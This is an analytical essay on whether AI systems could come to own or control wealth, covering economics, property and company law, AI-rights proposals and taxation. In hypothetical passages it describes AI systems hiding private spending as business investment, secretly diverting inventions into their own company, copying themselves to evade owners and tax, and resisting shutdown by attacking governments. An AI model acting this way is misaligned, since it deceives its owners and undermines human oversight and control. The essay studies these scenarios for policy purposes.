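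Statistics might not show how much AI systems consumed. Statisticians generally count a household's purchases as consumption and a company's new equipment as investment, whatever the equipment is for. An AI system that ran a company could therefore record its own consumption as business investment. Suppose the company earns 20 a year, and the system spends 14 on new factories and 6 on a data centre for a private project. The accounts would show investment of 20, including the 6 that the system consumed.

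The owners could notice because the data centre never earns anything. Productive assets grow by only 14%, and a rival that invested all 20 usefully would be nearly three times as large after twenty years. Competition therefore works against hidden consumption, just as it works against a bookkeeping system that hires more compute than it needs. It offers less protection if managers at every company hide consumption. Where competition does work, the fastest-growing companies are those whose managers want only growth, which is close to what Alexander feared.

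### Goods people want from other people

AI sellers may also lose human customers to human sellers. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* says that buyers once knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread. Factories then separated a product's value from its maker. The value of some things still depends on who supplies them. A concert by a perfect robot band, for example, would not be the same as one by human musicians.

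Philip Trammell examines these goods in Forethought's essay on whether labour is a luxury. In his simplest example, a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods matter far more, since they can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1. But each additional machine-made good adds less than the last. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, people spend about 9% of their budget on human work when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Machines could become so plentiful that nearly all consumer spending went to musicians and athletes.

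Trammell does not expect this. Enjoying human company or a human performance takes time, and machines will offer better ways to spend it. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi, he argues, and would not take a human-driven one even if it were free. Inventors also keep coming up with new goods. Coca-Cola Original fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, even though the company could limit the supply and nobody else could make it. Some wants, such as a longer life, may have no upper limit. Others, such as winning a lawsuit or a war, depend on outspending a rival. These examples also count against the purpose version of the demand argument, because they suggest people might never run out of things to buy from machines.

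His conclusion is about the labour share, which he expects to approach zero in the long run. It does not follow that AI systems would receive what workers lose, since the money would go to whoever owned the capital. If he is wrong and people spend 99% of their budgets on each other's work, AI sellers would be left with 1% of consumer spending. That would be a severe limit on their share of consumer sales, but not on sales between machine firms. Trammell makes this possible by giving machines an equation of their own:

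change in machines = s × A × K − δ × K

where s is the fraction of machines that build other machines, A is how many each can build in a year and δ is the fraction that wear out. Human work does not appear. If half the machines each built 0.6 new ones a year and 10% wore out, their number would double roughly every four years, even while people spent most of their money on concerts.

Somebody would still have to prefer owning more machines to attending more concerts. Trammell points out that rich people already compete over who owns the most impressive companies, and that some want to top the wealth rankings. In principle, two such people would be enough to push the capital share to 1, if they owned all the machines and never took a dividend.

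## What property and company law lets an AI system own

Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that AI counts as an object everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. An AI system that ran every machine would therefore own nothing. When an object does something with legal consequences, the law normally assigns those consequences to a subject. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for its bites, and also owns its puppies.

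Companies are also legal subjects, but of a special kind. Alexander and colleagues distinguish natural persons, whom the law recognises, from fictional persons, which the law creates. They argue that even where a river has legal personhood, the person is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river. Similarly, a company run by an AI system could be a legal person while the system itself remained an object.

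### One payment from contract to tax return

If a dental practice pays $100,000 for a year of AI bookkeeping at a price the AI system negotiated, the contract is still between the practice and the company that operates the system. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms, but the parties are the people or firms that use the software.

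The practice pays the money into the operator's bank account, and the balance is a debt the bank owes the operator. Even if the system knows the password and sends payments, it has no claim on the bank. With a cryptocurrency wallet, whoever has the key can move the coins, and no bank checks anyone's name. Shawn Bayern, a law professor cited in Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), argues that ordinary accounts could work this way too, since they need a passcode to function but not a named holder. A key gives the system control of the coins but not title to them. If the system earned them with the operator's software, the operator could claim them.

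The AI system files no tax return. At the end of the year, its operator reports $100,000 of income and deducts $90,000 for compute. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the operator owes $2,100 on the remaining $10,000 and keeps $7,900. Any dividend goes to the operator's shareholders.

The people behind the system also bear its losses. In October 2025 California's governor signed Assembly Bill 316. According to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025), the law prevents developers whose AI harmed someone from defending themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

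### The Thaler cases

The best-known lawsuits about AI and property did not ask for an AI system to own anything. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author and himself as the owner (Sterne Kessler, *IP Hot Topic*). The Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, although the Supreme Court could still take up the question in a later case.

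Thaler also applied for patents in several countries and named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor.

| Where | Result |
|---|---|
| United States | An appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a natural person can be an inventor |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Thaler in December 2023 |
| European Patent Office | The Board of Appeal accepted only human inventors |
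| Australia | A judge accepted DABUS in 2021, but the full court reversed the decision in 2022 |
| Switzerland | A federal court rejected DABUS as inventor in June 2025 |
| South Africa | The patent office granted a patent in 2021, without examining who the inventor was |

These rulings are weaker evidence about whether an AI system can own property than they may seem, because Thaler wanted the rights for himself. They bear more on which AI outputs anyone can own. In the United States, a picture with no human author has no copyright, so anyone may copy it and the operator of the system that made it has less to sell. The British court also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to its inventions, so a machine's owner, who usually gets the income from the machine, does not always get rights in the inventions it produces.

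### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). At the end of June 2026, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it seems to have stalled. LegiList's bill-tracking page, *HB 3546* (2026), shows no action after 21 April. In June the bill's sponsor told HPPR that he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas on AI (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

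Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise AI systems, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged the law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's definitions. The Washington bill came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river, and it covers weather and astronomical objects as well as AI. Votes for such laws are therefore weak evidence of how legislators would treat a much more capable AI system.

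Ohio's House Bill 469 deals only with AI. As introduced, it would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to the official summary, Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The bill's sponsor mainly wants to keep people from escaping blame. He told Route Fifty, in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), that courts must hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind."

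Most of these laws restate the default rule that an AI system cannot own property, which also applies in the other states. They mainly stop judges from departing from that rule. They do not change the legal status of companies, so a company that takes all its instructions from software is still a legal person. Only a rule such as Ohio's ban on leadership positions would restrict an AI system's control of a company. A later legislature could repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it says they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date.

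### Who owns what an orphaned system earns

The default rule depends on there being an owner, and an owner can die, dissolve or lose track of a system. Fagan gives an example in which a company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to search patent records for inventions that would connect existing ones, and also tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI finds several such inventions, keeps them secret and starts its own company, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical software based on them.

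Under present law, Orphan AI could not form the company, because a company needs legal persons behind it. Fagan therefore supposes that legislators have dropped this requirement. Even then, Parent could recover the value of its inventions, which would be nearly everything Orphan, Inc. earned, because the software depends on them completely.

If the link to Parent's inventions were weaker, Fagan would still give Parent the company under the doctrine of accession, which awards a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, crops to the owner of the soil, and interest to the owner of the deposit. When two people's goods are mixed into one product, it goes to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI did most of the work, but none of that work would have happened if Parent had not made Orphan AI.

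The analogies do not settle the matter. The philosopher David Hume counted a more "separate and independent" existence among the reasons for treating one part of a thing as more important, and Fagan admits that this could favour Orphan. He decides for Parent on economic grounds, because a company that expected to lose its systems' discoveries would spend less on building those systems. For the same reason, he rejects splitting the proceeds.

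Ownership is harder to assign when nobody can trace the system, perhaps because it copied itself without any label or because its maker wanted to avoid tax. If the system runs on servers that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm by accession. If it runs in a public cloud, he would apply first possession, the rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it, so the first person to decrypt the system and take control would own it. Governments could add a bounty when taking control would not otherwise be worth the effort.

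Existing law covers some of these situations. When an owner dies, property passes to heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. In Britain, the Crown takes a dissolved company's remaining property. Fagan sees little use in automatic state ownership, because a government that legally owned an untraceable system would still have to catch it, and without rivals it would have no reason to hurry. His own rule also depends on someone catching the system. American law prohibits breaking into computers, so legislators would first have to exempt the people hunting for it. If nobody could break the encryption, the system could go on earning without an owner.

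Such a system would also pay no tax. In the bookkeeping example, a taxed firm keeps $7,900 of a $100,000 fee, so an untraceable competitor could charge $97,900 and keep the same amount. Fagan worries that this advantage would cause ownerless systems to multiply. But they would gain no advantage from avoiding a profit tax where competition has already eliminated profit, so the danger is greater in markets where firms still earn a surplus.

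*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that pays for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the system then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. The paper compares it to a ship whose owner is hiding abroad, which a court can arrest under maritime law and sell to pay the victim. The paper suggests giving such AI systems a limited form of personhood, so that a court could seize their operating money or "arrest" their software.

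A court may not need to treat an AI system as a person to seize the assets it holds. Alexander and colleagues point out that a lawsuit against a thing does not make it a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court was deciding who could have the wine, and the casks had no rights. A court might similarly seize an orphaned system's bank balance on behalf of unknown owners and creditors. Seizing cryptocurrency would be harder if the system alone had the private key.

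### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible type of American company whose owners are called members. Bayern noticed that an LLC might survive without any members. In his scheme, someone forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement (the contract that sets out how the company is run) that requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving a legal person that has no human owner and is controlled by software.

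The statutes leave room to argue that an LLC can continue without members. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and Fagan points out that the 90-day rule is not among them. A founder could therefore try to override it in the agreement. New York allows 180 days or "such other period as is provided in the operating agreement", which comes close to permitting this outright.

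The lawyer Matthew Scherer read the same laws differently. He examined the statutes of New York and other states in 2018 and concluded that a permanent company without members was not viable. Fagan himself says it is uncertain whether such a company could lawfully outlast the 90-day grace period. A judge might well decide that legislators gave an LLC that time so that it could find a new member.

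Bayern's second version avoids the grace period. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and leaves. Neither company dissolves, because each still has a member. A court could still disregard the arrangement. Fagan notes that judges can already hold people liable for companies they set up to escape their obligations, and the founder of such a pair would be an obvious candidate.

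Other forms of company are less suitable. Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons. A partnership needs at least two partners to form and probably cannot continue with none.

A state can dissolve an LLC that stops filing reports, paying fees or keeping a registered agent, the contact who receives legal papers. An AI system could file on time and pay a commercial agent. But an applicant for an American tax number has to name an individual who is responsible for the company, and banks generally have to identify a person who controls a business before they open an account for it. A memberless company would have trouble truthfully naming either person. It could trade in cryptocurrency instead, but it would lose many ordinary customers and suppliers. There is no well-documented case of an AI system using either of Bayern's arrangements.

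In 2017 the law professor Lynn LoPucki treated Bayern's idea as a warning. He argued that "algorithmic entities", his term for companies that no human controls, could lawfully take most company forms in most countries. He doubted that any government could enforce a ban, because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to a more lenient jurisdiction. Jurisdictions compete for registration fees, so at least one is likely to be lenient. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. That prediction concerns unlawful wealth, but a company selling a lawful service such as bookkeeping could use the same gaps in enforcement.

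### Trusts, foundations and blockchain companies

In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and must use it for someone else's benefit. Courts in England and America traditionally insisted on a human beneficiary or a charitable purpose, so that somebody could complain if the trustee misused the money. Many American states now allow trusts for other purposes, such as looking after a pet. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a general purpose trust lasts at most 21 years, though a few states, including Delaware, let one continue indefinitely.

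When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died, she left $12 million for the care of her dog, which a judge reduced to $2 million (Cheong, 2026, *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*). A trust to keep an AI system running might work in a similar way. The trustee would pay for compute, and a court could reduce the fund if it was larger than the purpose required. Like the dog, the system would not own the money. It might have more influence than the dog, because it could advise the trustee on investments. But the trustee has to be a legal person, and a court can replace one who merely obeys the software. No AI system is known to have such a trust with nobody else in charge.

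A foundation is a legal person with no owners. Liechtenstein, Panama and Switzerland allow foundations, and the Cayman Islands let a foundation company continue without members as long as it has a supervisor to oversee the directors. Kulveit's imagined foundation for scientific progress would need a similar structure. Its AI systems could propose every decision, but people or companies would have to sit on the board and sign. Blockchain projects often use foundations to hold their money and software, which shows that ownerless funds are practical. Those foundations also have human boards, however, so they are not evidence that an AI system could run one alone.

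There are also company laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are blockchain organisations where members typically vote with digital tokens and software carries out the result. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021, and the software may manage the company. Of these statutes, Wyoming's comes closest to openly putting a program in charge. The company must still have at least one member, and someone must be able to update the software. It dissolves if it does nothing for a year, and the state can dissolve it if it no longer has a lawful purpose. In 2024, Wyoming added a non-profit form that requires at least 100 members.

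An unregistered DAO is still subject to the courts. In 2023 a federal court in California entered judgment against Ooki DAO, an unregistered organisation that ran a trading platform. The court treated the DAO as an association that regulators could sue, and ordered it to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website. People have mostly used DAOs to pool their own money. An AI system could run a DAO, but as long as the members are people or companies, they keep a claim to what the DAO owns.

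### Whether the law is a firm limit

In each of these arrangements, the company, foundation or trustee owns the assets. The AI system is a tool the owner uses, and it has title to nothing. People who regard the law as a firm limit can also point out that the schemes need other people's cooperation at many points, including from the bank that opens the account and the judge who interprets the operating agreement.

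Critics say that denying AI systems legal ownership does more to keep their names off the register than to protect people. Scherer rejected the memberless company but agreed that an AI system could effectively control an LLC, which would have much the same result as personhood. Cheong warns that the distinction between managing someone's property and owning it can quickly disappear in practice. She asks whether a thousand AI companions with inheritances could together buy an island or sway a market. If each had a $2 million fund, like the dog's, they would direct $2 billion in total.

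How serious this is depends on whether anyone has a claim against the company. If an AI manager runs an ordinary company badly, the shareholders can dismiss it, demand their dividends or go to court. A memberless company has no shareholders to do any of this. If one earned the bookkeeping system's $7,900 after tax every year and kept all of it, no human would receive the returns, as with Kulveit's foundation. The human-ownership argument would then fail for that company, though the legal argument would still hold.

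No AI system is known to have used this gap in the statutes. Courts have not tested Bayern's reading, and legislators could rule it out by making the 90-day rule compulsory. That would stop companies without members, but not companies whose only member signs whatever the system gives him. A ban on AI leadership like the one proposed in Ohio would have the same difficulty, because an inspector could check that a human held the post but would find it much harder to tell whether that person made the decisions.

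## What would change if AI systems were given property rights

Legislatures can allow AI systems to own property as well as forbid it. Several writers want them to allow it, mainly to keep people safe, because they think an AI system able to earn, save and sue would have less reason to steal or fight. If legislatures did this, the legal limit on AI wealth would disappear, leaving only the economic limits.

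### Why present law might lead to conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start with an AI system that is about as capable as people, can anticipate what they will do, and has goals that differ from its owner's. The owner has good reason to switch it off, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The system has no time or money of its own for pursuing its goals, since all its time and earnings belong to the owner. If it foresees the shutdown, it has a reason to resist the owner and to disable the police and the government, which would side with the owner.

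Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs, and treat each as a single decision-maker. A player can attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs do not attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the same holds for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither side could gain by changing its own move alone.

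The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. The order depends on assuming that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys a lot, and that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would give a different game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest game is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it does not show that present law would produce that game.

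They reject two simpler remedies. Threatening AI systems with punishment would add little, because the systems already expect to be shut down. A right not to be switched off would harm people about as much as it benefited the AIs, so the AIs would expect people to withdraw it once it became inconvenient.

### How trade changes the payoffs

The two sides could not sign a peace treaty, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for some compute to use as it liked, and sue if the buyer did not pay. It would also need property rights, or its owner could take the compute, and the right to sue for damage, or the buyer could threaten to destroy it.

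In the model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3. A successful attack yields 5,000 but ends the game, while the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, and trading has become the better strategy.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. This is too quick. If each exchange is worth only a fraction d of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

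3 / (1 − d)

which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a player could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer trade. With one exchange a year, the discount would have to be below 0.06%, and no number of further exchanges would help a less patient player. The result therefore depends on how much trade is worth each year compared with what an attacker could seize.

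Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AI systems rights early, while people could still dominate them, to show that people mean to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But all of this evidence concerns people, who cannot copy themselves and need each other's work.

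Since both sides earn 3 from every exchange, AI wealth in the model grows without limit. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems could amass wealth and that one might use it to become so powerful that it no longer needed people. They would attach duties to the rights, barring AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. The systems might also have to keep records of how they used compute, and they would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet caused harm. These rules restrict how AI systems may use money but don't limit how much they may have, so a system that bought land and data centres and stayed out of politics would comply.

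Their own arithmetic about war suggests that peace is compatible with AI systems owning nearly everything. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40%, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each side more than that. But if the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from war and people only 8%. Both sides would then do better under any peaceful split that left the AIs with between 72% and 92%.

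### A stake in secure property

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would leave human property alone even if people had no work to offer and lived off their investments. He reasons that a system that helped to rob people would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. His example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, totals roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they do not is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse.

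Hanson made a similar argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009), after his students told him they would want robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived. He compares living among much more capable robots to retiring abroad, where a retiree does not need her neighbours to share her values as long as they respect her property. He expects that people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable life if robots used the same law to settle their own disputes. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that older generations could pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than trying to prove that machines will always have benign values.

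Hanson says little about why powerful robots would keep obeying the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the website LessWrong, suggests that law works because a large group has committed itself to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then faces two obstacles that don't depend on human kindness. He has to recruit a majority before somebody reports the plan, and each recruit has to consider that a later majority might rob him.

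The mechanism fails if a single agent has more power than everyone else combined. It also weakens if an obvious line separates the robbers from their victims, because the robbers can then expect each other's support and believe the robbery will stop at that line. The essay therefore warns against separate laws for people and machines.

Assadi's argument fails under similar conditions: if one AI system rapidly overtakes the rest of civilisation, if AI systems coordinate so well that they can do without property law, or if they agree to respect only each other's property. The risk of a rapid overtaking depends partly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. AI systems that improve their own software get faster and faster at it if r is above 1, but their progress slows down if r is below 1. Assadi thinks r may recently have been about equally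 likely to be above or below 1. But a software explosion would leave no time to build many more chips or collect new data from the world, so he puts the chance of one at 5% to 10%. Others would put it much higher, and if they are right, his case is weaker.

He expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do, though not perfectly. Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal because they cannot prove what they know or guarantee that they will keep their promises. An AI system could show another its weights, but that proves little while nobody can fully interpret them. Two systems could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a back door in it. These are good reasons to doubt that rival companies' systems would act as one. They apply less to copies of a single model, which have the same weights and may have the same goals.

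Assadi also considers whether AI systems would side only with each other. He expects a slow takeoff to produce many organisations that mix people and machines, which would blur the line between the two. Present law draws that line sharply by treating all AI systems, and no people, as property. Assadi points out that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

His argument covers outright seizure better than slower losses. AI systems could respect everyone's property rights and still outbid people for land, or lobby for property taxes that people could not afford. Neither would make other owners fear for their property the way confiscation would.

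### Rich enough to be deterred

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett would grant AI agents rights such as owning property, making contracts and bringing legal claims, while keeping some technical controls on them. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear well before any could take over the world. He argues that if such an agent has no lawful way to pursue its goals, it will try to deceive people or escape. An agent that wanted paperclips and could own a factory would do better to make or buy them than to steal them and risk being deactivated.

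A critic replied that the agent would get even more paperclips by owning a factory and breaking the law whenever it expected to get away with it. Barnett answered that legislators could write laws that most agents would have no strong reason to break, though he accepted that some would break them anyway.

How well this works depends on how much the agent has to lose. If it has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything, an agent with $1 million in savings would gain on average only from thefts of more than about $667,000, while one with $100 would gain from any theft of more than about $67. The arguments from deterrence and from a stake in secure property therefore both require AI systems to hold substantial wealth. Wealth also gives a system more means to commit a large crime, which is the danger that Salib and Goldstein's duties address.

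Assadi gives another reason AI systems might end up with much less. If the systems owned their wages, developers would recover the cost of training only if the systems chose to pay. In the earlier example, a developer that spent $876 million on a model needed 10 cents from each hour of its work. No developer would spend that much without expecting the model to pay the 10 cents, so developers would have a commercial reason to build systems that want to repay them. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the degree of alignment as given.

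A system that repaid only its costs would keep any surplus. Developers would prefer one that gave them everything, and if they succeeded in building it, AI systems would own almost nothing despite having property rights. Barnett similarly argues that people would lose little by granting rights if alignment proved easy, because aligned systems could give their income away. However, a developer has to judge whether a system is willing to pay before it is free to refuse, and training could produce systems that merely promise to repay. Legislators could make repayment a legal debt, but developers would then have less reason to build systems that wanted to pay.

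### Whether AI systems would soon own everything

When Salib and Goldstein presented their proposal online, a reader asked whether sufficiently capable AI systems with property rights would soon own all property. Part of the answer was comparative advantage, the principle that a party gains by buying something when making it would mean giving up something more valuable.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is better at the work but hires Betty because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that wanted above all to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because any chips it used to steer a repair robot would find fewer primes.

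The reader replied that someone could create more AI workers. If Alice could start a second Alice for $20 an hour, the half hour spent on her tax return would cost her $10, and Betty would have to charge less than that. Salib and Goldstein had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that AI systems can copy themselves and so will not run short of time, but every copy needs chips and energy. If chips were so scarce that the price of renting compute rose to $1,000 an hour, the half hour would cost $500 again.

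Copying therefore removes the opportunity cost only in combination with chip production, which lowers the price of compute until the second Alice costs $20. Betty may still have a comparative advantage then, but that doesn't guarantee that $10 will buy her food. Salib and Goldstein add that if AI systems were short of energy, which people also need, the systems would do better to seize it than to trade. Their proposal to deny AI systems a right to copy themselves would not keep Betty's price up unless it also stopped companies from making copies.

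Cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to become relatively expensive as other industries improve, could also keep human income high. Suppose people spend $50 on cars and $50 on concerts. If cars become 90% cheaper and people buy the same number of each, concerts rise from 50% of spending to 91% ($50 of $55). Farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the economy in the twentieth century for this reason. The effect could keep income high only for people doing work that AI systems cannot do or that buyers want from a person. Even if most spending went to such work, AI systems that saved all their income could still come to own most of the capital.

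One of the paper's two authors conceded much of this in the discussion. He could imagine AI systems owning almost all property while people were still immensely wealthy by today's standards, much as South Koreans are rich although Americans are richer. That answer leaves no limit on the AI share of wealth. The reader suggested keeping a limit by law, either by granting rights to the first such systems but not to endless copies of them, or by capping how much an AI system may own.

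### Tax as the remaining limit

If AI systems could own property, governments could still tax it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests taxing AI wages at more than 50% and giving people the money. To hold down AI systems' share of wealth, the tax would also have to cover the returns on their savings, and the rate needed would depend on how high those returns were. In the earlier example, people earn 8% a year on their wealth and spend 3%, so it grows by 5%. If AI systems also earned 8% but spent nothing, the government would have to take 37.5% of their investment income to keep their wealth growing at the same rate as people's. If they earned 18%, the government would have to take about 72%.

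An income tax would slow the growth of AI wealth without capping it. With a 50% tax on both its pay and its returns, the bookkeeping system that saves $10,000 a year would have about $220,000 after thirty years, and its savings would still be growing. An annual wealth tax can stop the growth if its rate is higher than the return. With a 5% return and a 7% wealth tax, the system's savings would level off at $500,000, where the net loss of 2% a year equals the $10,000 it adds.

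The reader who compared machines to corporations objected that AI systems could avoid all such taxes. If the bookkeeping system recorded its private spending as a business expense, it would have no profit to tax. It could also set up companies in several countries and have them charge each other. Davidson granted that private spending disguised as business expenses would escape tax, but still thought taxation was a good solution where AI systems earned wages.

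Governments collect a lot of money from companies despite avoidance, so the comparison with corporations does not show that the tax would fail. They could also tax compute hire, which is harder to disguise than profit because data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity. A 5% tax would raise $4,500 from the bookkeeping system's $90,000 compute bill, whatever profit the system reported. But it would also fall on systems whose earnings go to people.

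A heavy tax would also weaken the safety case for granting rights. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a 50% tax would cut the AIs' gain from each exchange to 1.5, so they would need 3,334 exchanges instead of 1,667 before trade beat a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein worry that governments might tax AI systems until their rights meant little. They take some comfort from the fact that foreign companies and resident non-citizens, who often cannot vote either, rarely face such taxes because governments would lose the benefits of trading with them. A tax on AI systems alone would also draw a legal line between people and machines of the kind *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against. A wealth tax on every very large fortune would avoid drawing that line, though it would need the consent of the richest people as well.

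Kulveit replied to Davidson that taxing AI systems makes everyone depend more on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, and that the dependence would grow only for people who needed the tax revenue to live on. Since a small minority holds most shares, that could be most people. Davidson would not rely on tax alone. In his notes he considered companies that consisted only of AI systems and could legally own property, make profits and lobby the state. He wrote that he would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there was strong evidence that the systems were deeply aligned.

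## Historical cases of managed and perpetual wealth

Davidson prefers a human as the ultimate owner, which is an old arrangement. Roman masters owned the slaves who ran their shops, and English kings held title to revenues that other people came to spend. Such cases can show what is possible, for instance that an economic agent who is legally property can still build up savings, and they can suggest which conditions mattered. They cannot show how likely the same outcome is with AI, partly because writers choose cases that suit their argument. The people in these cases were also all human, so they could not copy themselves, and none was far more capable than the people trying to restrain them.

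### Landowners and industrialists

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares people after AGI to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and the new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, but within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become a minor force. Kulveit cited the essay in the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in response to the idea that people could live off their investments.

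Millidge's explanation starts with the shift in capital from farmland to factories, which earned more and which owners could keep building. Someone who spread his money across every established business would have missed most of the growth, because it came from newcomers, many of whom started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landlords also lost an advantage in bargaining. They knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of his surplus, but they did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the extra profit. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up capital in similar ways, from gains that existing owners fail to capture.

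He concludes that the old owners' share must shrink unless they capture all the new wealth. This is true in the long run, but the speed depends on the size of the leak. Suppose the old owners start with everything, a fraction q of the growth in their wealth goes to newcomers, and everyone reinvests at the same rate. After the economy has doubled n times,

old owners' share = 2^(−q·n)

If q is 1%, the share halves after 100 doublings, or about 1,400 years at 5% growth. If q is 50%, it halves after two doublings, or 28 years. Millidge thinks more than half leaks in practice.

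Historians have found that British landowners adapted better than his account suggests. Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, looked up what 250 landowners from three English counties left when they died. Their personal wealth held up overall, even though farming was in decline for much of the period, because many families had moved money into mining, railways, banking and bonds. Investing in a new industry could also be simple. By the 1860s, four companies collected 44% of British railway revenue, so a landowner could invest in much of the industry by buying shares in those four.

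The Strode family of Devon was late to move its wealth from land into securities. In the summer of 1919 they auctioned land with a reserve price of about £43,000, and most of the buyers were farmers. The following January, George Strode told his broker to put £22,000 into eleven securities, including £15,000 in Australian state bonds. He refused to speculate, and most of his choices paid between 3% and 5%. A family could live comfortably on such a portfolio but was unlikely to keep its share of a fast-growing economy.

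The law had made selling land harder for earlier generations. Under a family settlement, the heir held the estate only for life and had limited power to sell it. The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 let him sell the land and reinvest the money, but the proceeds still belonged to the settlement. Rules meant to preserve a family's wealth had therefore also kept it in land while land was losing value.

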